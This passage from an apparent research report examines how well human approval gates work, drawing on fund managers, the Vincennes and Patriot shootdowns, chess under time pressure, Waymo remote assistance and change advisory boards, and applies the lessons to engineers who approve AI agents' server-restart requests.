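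The 2019 draft introduces the feedback explanation with the words "we can only speculate". That caution is fair, because the researchers did not compare managers who kept track of stocks after selling them with managers who didn't. An experiment could make this comparison by sending some managers a regular report on the stocks they had sold.

The earnings result also counts against the simplest version of the explanation, in which managers never learned to sell because they never saw how their sales turned out. If that were so, looking harder at a stock wouldn't help them much. More plausibly, they can sell well but don't realise that their hasty sales lower returns, so they see no reason to take more time. Inattention would then cause the bad sales, and the lack of feedback would keep managers from correcting the habit. The data give direct but imperfect support for the role of inattention,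 while the role of feedback is a reasonable guess.

Even a manager who did follow the stocks she had sold would struggle to learn that she sells badly. After 28 days, the stocks that managers had sold were doing no better than the random alternative, and the loss built up only over the following months. Single outcomes are also noisy. Suppose that a year after a sale, the stock is typically 30 percentage points ahead of or behind the average of the other holdings. The manager would then need about 5,600 sales to distinguish an average loss of 0.8 points from bad luck. The average manager sells shares in about eight stocks a month, so this would take about 60 years. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues could detect the loss because they had data on two million sales from hundreds of portfolios.

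### Skill where there should be none

Kahneman and Klein argue that individual stock prices are nearly unpredictable because they already reflect any useful public information. They accept that an analyst may be good at judging a company, but doubt that she can tell whether its stock is underpriced. Managers who gain 116 basis points a year from their purchases seem to contradict this.

The conflict is smaller than it appears. With the same assumption about noise, a gain of 116 basis points means that the purchased stock beats the alternative between 51 and 52 times in a hundred, so "close to unpredictable" is a fair description. Clients also choose these managers partly for their past returns, so the sample is better than the profession as a whole. Kahneman and Klein were asking when to trust intuition, whereas these purchases usually follow long research. The managers' success shows that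 patient work can find a small advantage in a very difficult environment, but it doesn't support trusting a quick feeling about the market. The decisions that the managers seem to have made quickly did worse than chance.

The study also complicates the idea of fractionated expertise. The 2019 draft cites Kahneman and Klein on this idea but notes that its managers have sold about as often as they have bought throughout their careers, and seem able to do both. A person can therefore have a skill and still not use it in a task she regards as a chore. A reviewer may well see an approval request as a chore, because it interrupts the work she was hired to do. The earnings result suggests, but does not prove, that an engineer will judge a restart better if the request reaches her while she is already examining that server.

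### What a reviewer finds out

A reviewer's feedback is even more one-sided than a fund manager's. A stock still has a price after the manager sells it, so she could look up what her decision cost. A restart that a reviewer rejects never takes place, and nobody can look up how it would have gone. What she is likely to learn depends on her answer:

| | The restart was timely | The restart was mistimed |
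|---|---|---|
| **She approves it** | Nothing goes wrong | Harm, which somebody may or may not trace to the approval |
| **She rejects it** | Perhaps a complaint about the delay, or a crash if memory runs out | Usually nothing |

Silence can therefore mean that she was right to approve, right to reject, wrong to reject, or wrong to approve without anyone noticing. If a restart interrupts a sale for a minute, the shop's takings for the day are slightly lower. The loss appears in another department's figures, perhaps the next morning, and many other things also raise or lower those figures. To connect the loss with the approval, someone has to estimate what the shop would have taken without the restart. Fund managers hardly ever make this kind of comparison for their own sales.

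The hypothetical reviewer of 1,000 restarts let five of the 20 mistimed ones through and wrongly stopped 49 good ones. If her colleagues trace one of those five back to her approval, she learns of one mistake in 1,000 decisions, although she made 54. She can't calculate her detection rate, because she can't tell the 15 rejections that prevented harm from the 49 that only caused delay.

A reviewer who approved everything would have more to learn from, because all 20 mistimed restarts would go ahead and some would cause visible trouble. A reviewer who is better at stopping mistimed actions gets less evidence about what they look like.

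The feedback she does get can make her approve more or refuse more without making her better at judging whether an action is timely. If colleagues complain about every delay and nobody traces the harm from bad approvals, she will probably learn to approve. If someone traces an outage to her and blames her for it, she may start refusing anything similar, and a run of days without an outage will seem to prove her right.

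Job and admissions interviews have the same gap, because interviewers rarely see how the people they turned down would have done. Interviewers can be confident without knowing this. In the experiments in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), people could make sense of virtually anything an interviewee said, and they even preferred an interview with random answers to no interview at all. The paper begins with a rare case in which an institution did see how applicants it had rejected performed. In 1979 a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had at first rejected, largely because of impressions from interviews. They did about as well as the students it had initially chosen.

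A company could deliberately do something similar by letting a few rejected actions, chosen at random, go ahead if any harm would be small and easy to undo. Restarting the checkout during a sale wouldn't qualify. For actions like that, the company can record each rejected request and have someone check the next day what was happening at the time. If no sale or release was under way and the server soon ran out of memory, the rejection was probably a mistake. The same person can check a sample of approvals, including those that nobody complained about. Since mistimed actions are rare, it makes sense to pool results from many reviewers, as Inalytics did with fund managers. The check will still miss any reason for waiting that nobody recorded, which is the kind a company most needs a human reviewer to catch.

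## Air defence crews deciding in minutes

An air defence crew may have only a few minutes to decide whether to shoot at an approaching aircraft, while fund managers can take days over a sale. The crew can kill a planeload of passengers if they fire at the wrong aircraft, or be killed themselves if they wait too long. In 1988 and 2003, trained American crews shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. Both cases show how expert judgement can fail when people are short of time and know the situation only through instruments and each other's reports.

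### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the event from interviews and the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar picture and the buttons operators pressed.

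The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 6:47 UTC, 47 nautical miles away. Under standing orders, the crew labelled any aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy".

At about 6:50, an operator read a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aircraft send such codes automatically in reply to a signal from a ship, and the airliner sent only a civilian code throughout its flight. The operator may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment did not follow moving planes automatically and he had left it aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.

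He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague labelled the plane's symbol "F-14" on the large screens. A minute later, another officer noticed that the plane was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, raised his hand to show that he had heard.

Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected none of the radar signals an attacking fighter might emit. When the plane was about 15 miles away, the sailor who coordinated information about aircraft began reporting, and eventually shouting, that it was losing height. Rogers turned the firing key at 6:54:05. The airliner was still climbing when the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet.

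Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the investigation, estimated that Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

### How the first interpretation survived

The crew's picture of the aircraft differed from the ship's own recordings in several ways:

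| | What crew members reported or recalled | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| **Identification code** | A military code linked to F-14s | Only a civilian code |
| **Altitude** | Falling as it came close | Rising until the missiles hit |
| **Speed** | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| **Route** | Veering into an attack position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from the centre |

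Navy medical experts suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". He was sure the plane was an F-14, and an attacking F-14 would come down towards the ship. The investigators also offered a simpler explanation, that in the excitement he may have confused the plane's altitude, which was rising, with its distance, which was falling.

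Other evidence fitted an airliner as well as it fitted a fighter. The plane flew almost straight at the Vincennes, but the ship had moved to within a mile of the centre of a civilian air route. The plane didn't answer repeated radio warnings, but an airline pilot busy with take-off was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. An operator checked the airline timetable when the plane first appeared, but found no matching departure because the flight was running late. Each of these facts seemed to confirm the crew's belief that they were facing a fighter.

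The officer who advised Rogers on air threats could have caught the altitude mistake by glancing at the display in front of him, which showed the correct figure. He passed on the coordinator's report without looking. He later explained that he trusted people he had worked with and found reliable: "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude.

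It is less clear how many people believed at the time that the plane was descending. Three others supported the coordinator, but perhaps not independently. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but investigators found from the tapes that the plane passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell into the sea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first wrongly announced to the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor.

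The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the plane would still have counted as an assumed enemy without the F-14 label and could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. All three considered the captain's decision reasonable given what his crew had told him. They were judging their own forces, so readers should treat this verdict with more caution than the tapes.

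The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, based on its path, the lack of radar signals, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, and past experience. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight. His task was easier because the plane wasn't heading for his ship, but his judgement shows that a trained officer could reach the right conclusion in those few minutes.

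### An approval from a distance

The crew of the Vincennes also had to ask permission to fire, which makes the case unusually similar to an approval gate. At 6:51 they told the commander of the Middle East task force that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that they intended to fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away. He agreed, on condition that they warned the aircraft first.

According to the US Department of Defense, the officer whom the Vincennes asked for permission had no time to verify what the ship had told him. He considered that the ship had identified an F-14, that the aircraft was flying towards the ship, and that the crew would give a warning. The first two points came from the people asking for permission, so his approval gave the decision more authority without adding a second check of the evidence. The warning was a sensible safeguard, but the pilot's failure to answer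 it counted against him.

Someone who approves an agent's request to restart a server can be in the same position. If the agent has wrongly concluded that memory is the problem, the request will describe a memory problem, and a second reviewer who reads the same request is likely to make the same mistake as the first.

### The Patriot shootings

The Vincennes crew believed the wrong altitude even though their computer had the right one. In the 2003 Iraq war, by contrast, the US Army's Patriot missile system gave its crews wrong information and they believed it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three airmen.

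The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) covers the British aircraft, a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait.

The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The computer's criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land happened to meet them. The Ministry of Defence inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

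The crew did check by signalling the aircraft to identify itself, but they got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the pilot or navigator. The computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so this check added little to the classification. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

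The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising typical threats but not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

This training suited a war with heavy missile attacks, for which the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, explains that a largely automatic system would be needed. In Iraq, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at coalition aircraft 82% of the time. With 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, that figure would fall to about 4%, so trusting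 the system could be sensible.

The Tornado case is good evidence of automation bias, but the inquiry also lists several other causes, including the broken transponder and the route the Tornado had to fly. A more sceptical crew would still have had very little to check the classification against. Trust in the system also had benefits. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles, and none of the missiles did any damage. Neither inquiry's published summary gives the number of times a crew correctly refused to fire at an aircraft that the computer had misclassified, so nobody can work out the crews' detection rate.

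### What chess shows about speed

Researchers can't tell from accidents how much of the trouble came from lack of time, because other things went wrong too. Chess allows a cleaner test because they can give the same players more or less time and have a computer grade their moves.

Klein's recognition-primed decision model suggests that experts should decide almost as well when they have to hurry, since recognising a pattern takes almost no time. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall tested this in 1988 with three chess masters and three weaker players, who had about two minutes per move in normal games and about five seconds in blitz games. Only the weaker players' moves got worse in blitz.

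Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out two weaknesses besides the tiny sample. A chess expert graded the moves subjectively, and in the normal games these grades did not distinguish the masters from the weaker players, although the masters should have won almost every game against them. A measure that fails to detect such a large difference in skill could easily miss the effect of hurrying.

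In 2012 Moxley and colleagues gave chess players five minutes to find the best move in a position while thinking aloud. They used a computer to compare the first move each player mentioned with the player's final choice. The final moves were better, for strong and weaker players alike, and the gain was largest in difficult positions. The stronger players stuck with their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. These first ideas were not quite snap judgements, however. Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) note in *Intuition in chess* that players in such experiments typically spend a couple of minutes getting to know a position before they suggest a move.

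Vidulich and Tsang's own data come from 20 grandmasters who played the same opponents at about three minutes and at about 7.5 seconds per move. The researchers measured how much worse each move was than the computer's best move, in units roughly equal to the value of a pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in the slow games to 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse.

They can also tell when hurrying is safe. In a second study, of 11 world championship matches, Vidulich and Tsang found that the champions' very quick moves were usually good when they had plenty of time left. Quick moves made in the last five minutes before a deadline were much worse. The champions apparently chose to move fast in positions they understood, but close to a deadline they had to move fast whether or not they understood the position.

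Quick judgements can still be useful. Chassy and colleagues showed 63 strong chess players a position for five seconds and asked who was ahead and by how much. Differences in skill accounted for 44% of the variation in their errors, so the better players saw more in the same time. Everyone did worse when there were more pieces. A rushed expert can therefore judge much better than a rushed novice, but still worse than they would with time to think.

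### Time to think and time to look

Some of what the crews in the Gulf and in Kuwait believed about their situation was false, and no amount of reasoning from those beliefs would have corrected them. A chess player, by contrast, can see the whole position accurately, so extra time on a difficult move goes into working out what follows from it.

Rogers gained nearly two minutes by not firing at 20 miles. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun. Neither he nor his adviser read the altitude on a console, though doing so would have taken only a few seconds. Thinking harder for another minute wouldn't have helped the Patriot crew much, but if they had waited that long, they would probably have seen from the Tornado's path that it was an aircraft.

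The experiments and accidents suggest that deciding quickly harms judgment least when the pattern is familiar and the display is accurate, and most when the case is rare and the evidence reaches people through a machine or another person's interpretation. The chess studies support the claim about familiarity well. The claim about displays rests on a few accidents that investigators studied because they ended badly, and nobody has counted the quick decisions that went right.

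For the engineer who approves server restarts, this means a longer time limit is not enough. If she has ten minutes but only the agent's request, she can reread it, and it will sound as convincing as before. A live graph of customer payments would let her see within thirty seconds that a sale is on. Her deadlines are also rarely as unavoidable as a missile's. A server about to run out of memory can't wait, but often the only reason to hurry is that other requests are queuing behind this one, which her employer can do something about.

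### What the Navy changed

After visiting a mock-up of the Vincennes's control room, Crowe thought that a captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. He recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. Crist suggested a programme to study how stress affects crews on complex warships, using simulated battles designed to overload them.

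The Navy later funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers built a prototype display that showed how an aircraft's altitude had changed over time and listed the evidence for and against its being a threat. They also developed training in which crews reviewed their own teamwork after an exercise. They tested these ideas in simulators, which can show whether officers read a situation more accurately with a new display. It is much harder to establish whether the changes prevent crews from shooting at the wrong aircraft in real operations, because such shootings are too rare for a before-and-after comparison.

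The problem remained in 2003. The Defense Science Board again asked for changes to displays, software and training, this time for the Army's Patriots, and wanted operators to have more control over what the system did. More control helps only if operators have information on which to base their decisions, so the board also wanted air defence systems to share what they detected.

The prototype's list of evidence for and against a threat would adapt well to an approval screen. An agent that asks to restart the shop's server could be required to state what would make this a bad moment, such as a surge in orders, and the screen could show the current number of orders beside the agent's answer. That number should come straight from the payment system. If the agent supplies it, the reviewer has to rely on information from the party asking for approval, as the commander who approved the Vincennes's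 request did.

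## Remote assistants answering robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote assistants to answer questions from its driverless cars. A car can send a question when it meets something ambiguous, and an assistant replies from an operations centre that may be in another state or in the Philippines. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the reply is advice that the car's software can use or reject, and assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. The arrangement is still close to an approval gate, because a car may stand still until it gets an answer and then drive on as a result.

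Remote assistance failed in two incidents in the winter of 2025–26. In Austin, a robotaxi could safely wait for an answer, but the remote assistant gave it the wrong one. Answers in the San Francisco incident came too late to be useful.

### The school bus in Austin

Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side, were out, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used video to reconstruct what happened next for its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

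An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

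The car's fallback was to stand still, which was right, but the remote assistant's answer ended the stop. Waiting would have done very little harm because the car was empty. Nobody would have had to judge when to stop waiting, since the bus driver would soon fold in the stop arms and leave.

The cars were also unreliable on their own. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled its cars in December over a software fault that could make them stop for a school bus and then drive on. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The NTSB's preliminary report describes an assistant's answer only for 12 January, so human error may explain few of these incidents.

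The NTSB is still investigating the incident and has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026, and he notes that the NTSB's recommendations are not binding. The board has since added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In November the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a review of whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was complete.

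### Why the assistant may have been wrong

Any explanation of the assistant's answer is guesswork until the NTSB publishes more. Lack of expertise seems an unlikely cause, because flashing red lights and a stop sign on a yellow bus are very clear cues. When cues are this clear, Kahneman and Klein would expect people to fail mainly through lapses of attention.

The assistant may also have had a poor view. The three cars that passed first drove between the Waymo and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so the assistant could miss them in a still picture or a brief glance. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo and the school district have been testing how Waymo's cars respond to the lighting patterns on stop arms. The article's headline overstates the NTSB's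 findings.

Traffic that keeps moving past a bus also suggests that the bus's signals are off. If the assistant saw the other cars pass, that would have supported the wrong answer, much as the late departure of Flight 655 supported the Vincennes crew's belief that it was a fighter. The drivers of those cars were on the scene and still broke the law. The school district recorded thousands of these violations that year, the vast majority by human drivers. But a driver may see the signals and ignore them to save time, and a remote assistant has no obvious reason to do that.

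Senator Edward J. Markey's office suggests two other possibilities in *Remote Back Seat Operators*: the assistant had no US driving licence, or was looking at outdated information because of a slow connection. Neither is very convincing. Waymo's assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The typical delay between a car and Waymo's American centres is 0.15 seconds each way, and the bus apparently had its signals on throughout.

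The wording of the question may have mattered too. The assistant was asked to identify the bus's signals, but the car's software in effect treated the answer as permission to drive. An assistant asked "May the car pass this bus while children are boarding?" might look for longer.

An automated check could have made the assistant's answer less important. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars reliably obeyed the law, and Waymo refused. Koopman mentions the narrower option of avoiding school buses at the positions shown in online tracking apps. A bus's position doesn't show whether its stop arms are out, but a nearby bus is a good reason to keep a car waiting even when an assistant answers that there are no active signals.

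### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited for answers on streets that were already jammed.

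The city held a hearing on the incident on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. This is half the size of Waymo's nationwide fleet two months later, so the figure may count some cars more than once. People had to go out and retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

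Waymo apologised at the hearing and said the surge had also slowed its hotline for police and firefighters. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The published figures don't show how many of the stalled cars were waiting for a confirmation, or whether the car that delayed the ambulance was one of them.

Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* offered several possible explanations before Waymo gave its own. The power cut might have disrupted the cars' wireless connections, the cars might have rejected the assistants' advice, or the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo confirmed that there was a queue but did not rule out the other explanations.

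### When requests arrive faster than answers

A queue like this can grow very long even if every assistant works at normal speed. Waymo has not published how many requests it received, so the figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose ten assistants are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send about 12 a minute, and a car rarely has to wait for someone to be free. Then the power fails, and the cars send 30 a minute. Each minute, ten more requests arrive than the assistants can answer. If they answer the oldest request first, the wait grows like this:

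| Time since the power failed | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 300 | 15 minutes |

If requests drop back to 12 a minute after half an hour, the backlog shrinks by only eight requests a minute and takes another 38 minutes to clear. By the time a car gets its answer, the traffic around it may have changed completely.

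Real queues can be better or worse than this. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an assistant answers, which removes those requests from the queue. But Smith noticed in pictures of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others. A blocked car may also need help, but answering its request does no good until the car in front has moved. Assistants who take requests strictly in order can spend time on cars that can't move yet.

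The surge was so large because the requests had a common cause and so came together. If cars got into difficulty independently, at an average of 12 a minute, more than 20 requests would arrive in only about 1% of minutes, and the assistants would soon catch up. Thirty requests a minute for half an hour would practically never happen by chance. A company that plans for ordinary variation can therefore have enough assistants for years and still have far too few during a power cut.

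Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. If this information halved the requests in the example to 15 a minute, no lasting backlog would form. To prevent one with staff alone, the company would need 15 assistants instead of ten, and the extra five would have little to do on most days.

This remedy suits the problem because the cars were all missing the same fact. One person can confirm that a district has no power and tell every car there. Each car still has to judge the crossing traffic for itself. One risk is that a mistake in the shared information affects every car at once, while an assistant's wrong answer usually affects only one.

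Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each confirmation may well have made a crossing slightly safer. The drawback became obvious only when hundreds of cars needed confirmations on the same afternoon.

The engineer who approves server restarts could face the same surge. If a fault at a cloud provider slows down every service, agents managing a hundred servers may all ask within a few minutes to restart them. Their requests would omit the fact she needs, that the fault lies elsewhere and restarting won't help. A check on the provider's status could hold the requests until she has looked into the common cause.

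### Where a car stands while it waits

Staying stopped in front of the school bus was safe because the law required it and other drivers should have expected it. A car waiting at a dark intersection is hardly noticeable after ten seconds but is an obstacle after 15 minutes. Even a short wait can do harm when the car is in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin the weekend before the article appeared. A police officer, not a remote assistant, got in and drove the car out of the way.

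Smith argues that what a car does while it waits should affect how we classify it. Engineers call a car "level 4" if it can handle all the driving within set limits and bring itself to a safe stop without human help. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

In replies to Senator Markey, who asked seven companies about their remote assistants in February 2026, other companies described fallbacks that appear better. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its assistants' workload and can take cars out of service when it gets too high, which limits the number of new requests.

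Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar fallback for cars that lose their connection, which find a suitable place to pull over. In a long queue, however, the connection still works and an answer may come at any moment. This may be why some cars in San Francisco stayed where they were, although Waymo has not confirmed this. The company eventually suspended the service and directed the cars to pull over and park.

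A time limit on waiting would help in such cases, but the right limit depends on where the car is. A car that pulled over after waiting 30 seconds for an answer would clear a dark intersection. In front of a school bus, the same rule could send the car past boarding children to find a place to park. Companies need to choose a fallback for each kind of request and check that it remains safe for as long as an answer might take.

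### Who answers, and Waymo's defence

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo reserves complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions and talking to the police, for a team based in the United States. By late November the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The February figures don't show how many assistants now support it. Waymo expects to need fewer per mile as its software improves. It sets staffing levels using forecasts by city, time of day and number of trips, which can anticipate rush hour but not sudden events such as a fire at a substation.

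Assistants train with lectures, simulations built from recorded events, and supervised work on live requests. They must pass a test for each type of request before they answer it alone, and they retrain every six months. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, visited one of the centres for several days in 2025 and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidelines on remote assistance.

Waymo gives the average time from a car's request to an assistant's answer as "a matter of seconds". That may well be true, but cars could have waited far longer on one afternoon without much changing an average over millions of miles. Markey also asked for worst-case delays, but Waymo's reply gives no worst-case figure for how long a car waits for an answer.

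Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and speed, which can conflict. If the ten assistants in the example took 45 seconds over each request instead of 30, they could answer only about 13 a minute, barely more than the 12 a minute that arrive on an ordinary day. A company with a fleet to keep moving therefore has good reason to want quick answers. But the car in front of the school bus could have waited another 15 seconds without harm, so it makes sense to allow more time for questions where the car can safely wait.

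The company's main defence is that its cars control the driving and can reject bad advice. It cites a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. This safeguard works when the car's sensors can show that the advice is dangerous. It is much weaker when the car asks for help because its software can't interpret what the sensors detect. In Austin, the car asked whether the bus had active signals, received the wrong answer and acted on it. Markey's office reasonably cites this as a reason to doubt the companies' claims that their cars ignore dangerous advice.

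Remote assistance can also be useful. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit and slightly injured a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road. The NTSB reports that an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had already stopped, so the assistant did not have to decide in a few seconds whether it was safe to drive on.

Waymo also defends its service with its safety record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, it counted 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. This record is relevant to whether robotaxis should be on the road, but it shows little about how often assistants answer correctly, because a car that wrongly passes a school bus appears in it only if it hits someone. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants step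 in, and Waymo also withheld details of any incidents that assistants had contributed to. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can work out the assistants' detection rate.

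## Software release approvals and approvals that go out of date

Waymo's remote assistants usually answer within seconds, but in many companies an engineer waits days for a committee to approve a software change before it can go live. For decades, companies have asked people whether a change should go live now, so there is more evidence about these approvals than about robotaxis. Long waits also give approvals more time to go out of date.

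### Boards, windows and freezes

Most companies call such a committee a change advisory board. In the typical board Yates describes in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, people from around the company meet about once a week and work through a long list of changes, asking the same one or two questions about each, such as whether it will cause downtime. A change that took an hour to write can wait a week. Yates was writing for a company that sells release software, so he has some reason to make boards look bad. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, companies have boards because they hope to reduce risk and because regulators often require someone other than the author to approve a change.

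Companies also control timing directly, by agreeing on release windows, when a team may put changes live, and freezes, when it may not. Meta has frozen its code over Black Friday because more people use its services then and fewer engineers are at work to fix whatever breaks.

The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, reviewed how firms handled technology changes in 2019 and found that failed changes caused about a quarter of their most severe incidents. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and some boards rejected none.

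A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that a board is rubber-stamping changes. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. When so few changes go wrong, even a perfect board would approve nearly all of them. Only 1.5% of emergency changes led to an incident, even though they usually leave the least time for review. The regulator thought firms might take more care over them.

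The FCA also suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, as Simmons & Simmons report in *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. An air traffic controller keeps two planes from using the runway at once but doesn't inspect their engines. If boards work this way, they may be better at judging when a change should happen than whether it is correct. Their approval rate wouldn't show this, because a board that finds a clash between two changes can approve both for different days.

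### What surveys found about outside approval

The best-known evidence against boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme, now part of Google Cloud, that surveys people who build and run software. It measures performance in four ways: how often a team releases changes, how long a finished change takes to be released, how long the team takes to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes cause a failure that needs fixing.

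*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analyses the surveys from 2014 to 2017. The surveys received 23,000 responses from over 2,000 companies, according to shavo007's *Book review accelerate and my experience in high performing organisations* (2022). In a passage that Yates quotes, Forsgren and her co-authors report that teams that needed outside approval released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures. They found that outside approval had no correlation with the share of changes that failed, and concluded that it is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

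DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* report. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if a board or senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. It also found support for the idea that approvals could make releases riskier by slowing teams down, which leads them to save up changes and release them in larger batches that fail more often.

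These correlations don't show that boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after problems with releases, so companies with unreliable software may be more likely to have a board even if the board helps. The figure of 2.6 also partly measures delay, because two of the four measures are how quickly and how often a team releases, and a weekly meeting limits both by design. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that most probably came from organisations already familiar with the fast-release methods it favours.

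The finding about failures matters most for approval gates, but the survey measured failures coarsely. Respondents chose a range for the share of their changes that fail, and the lowest range was 0 to 15%. The median answer was in this range for every group except the low performers. If a board had cut a team's failures from 10% to 5%, the team's answer would have stayed the same.

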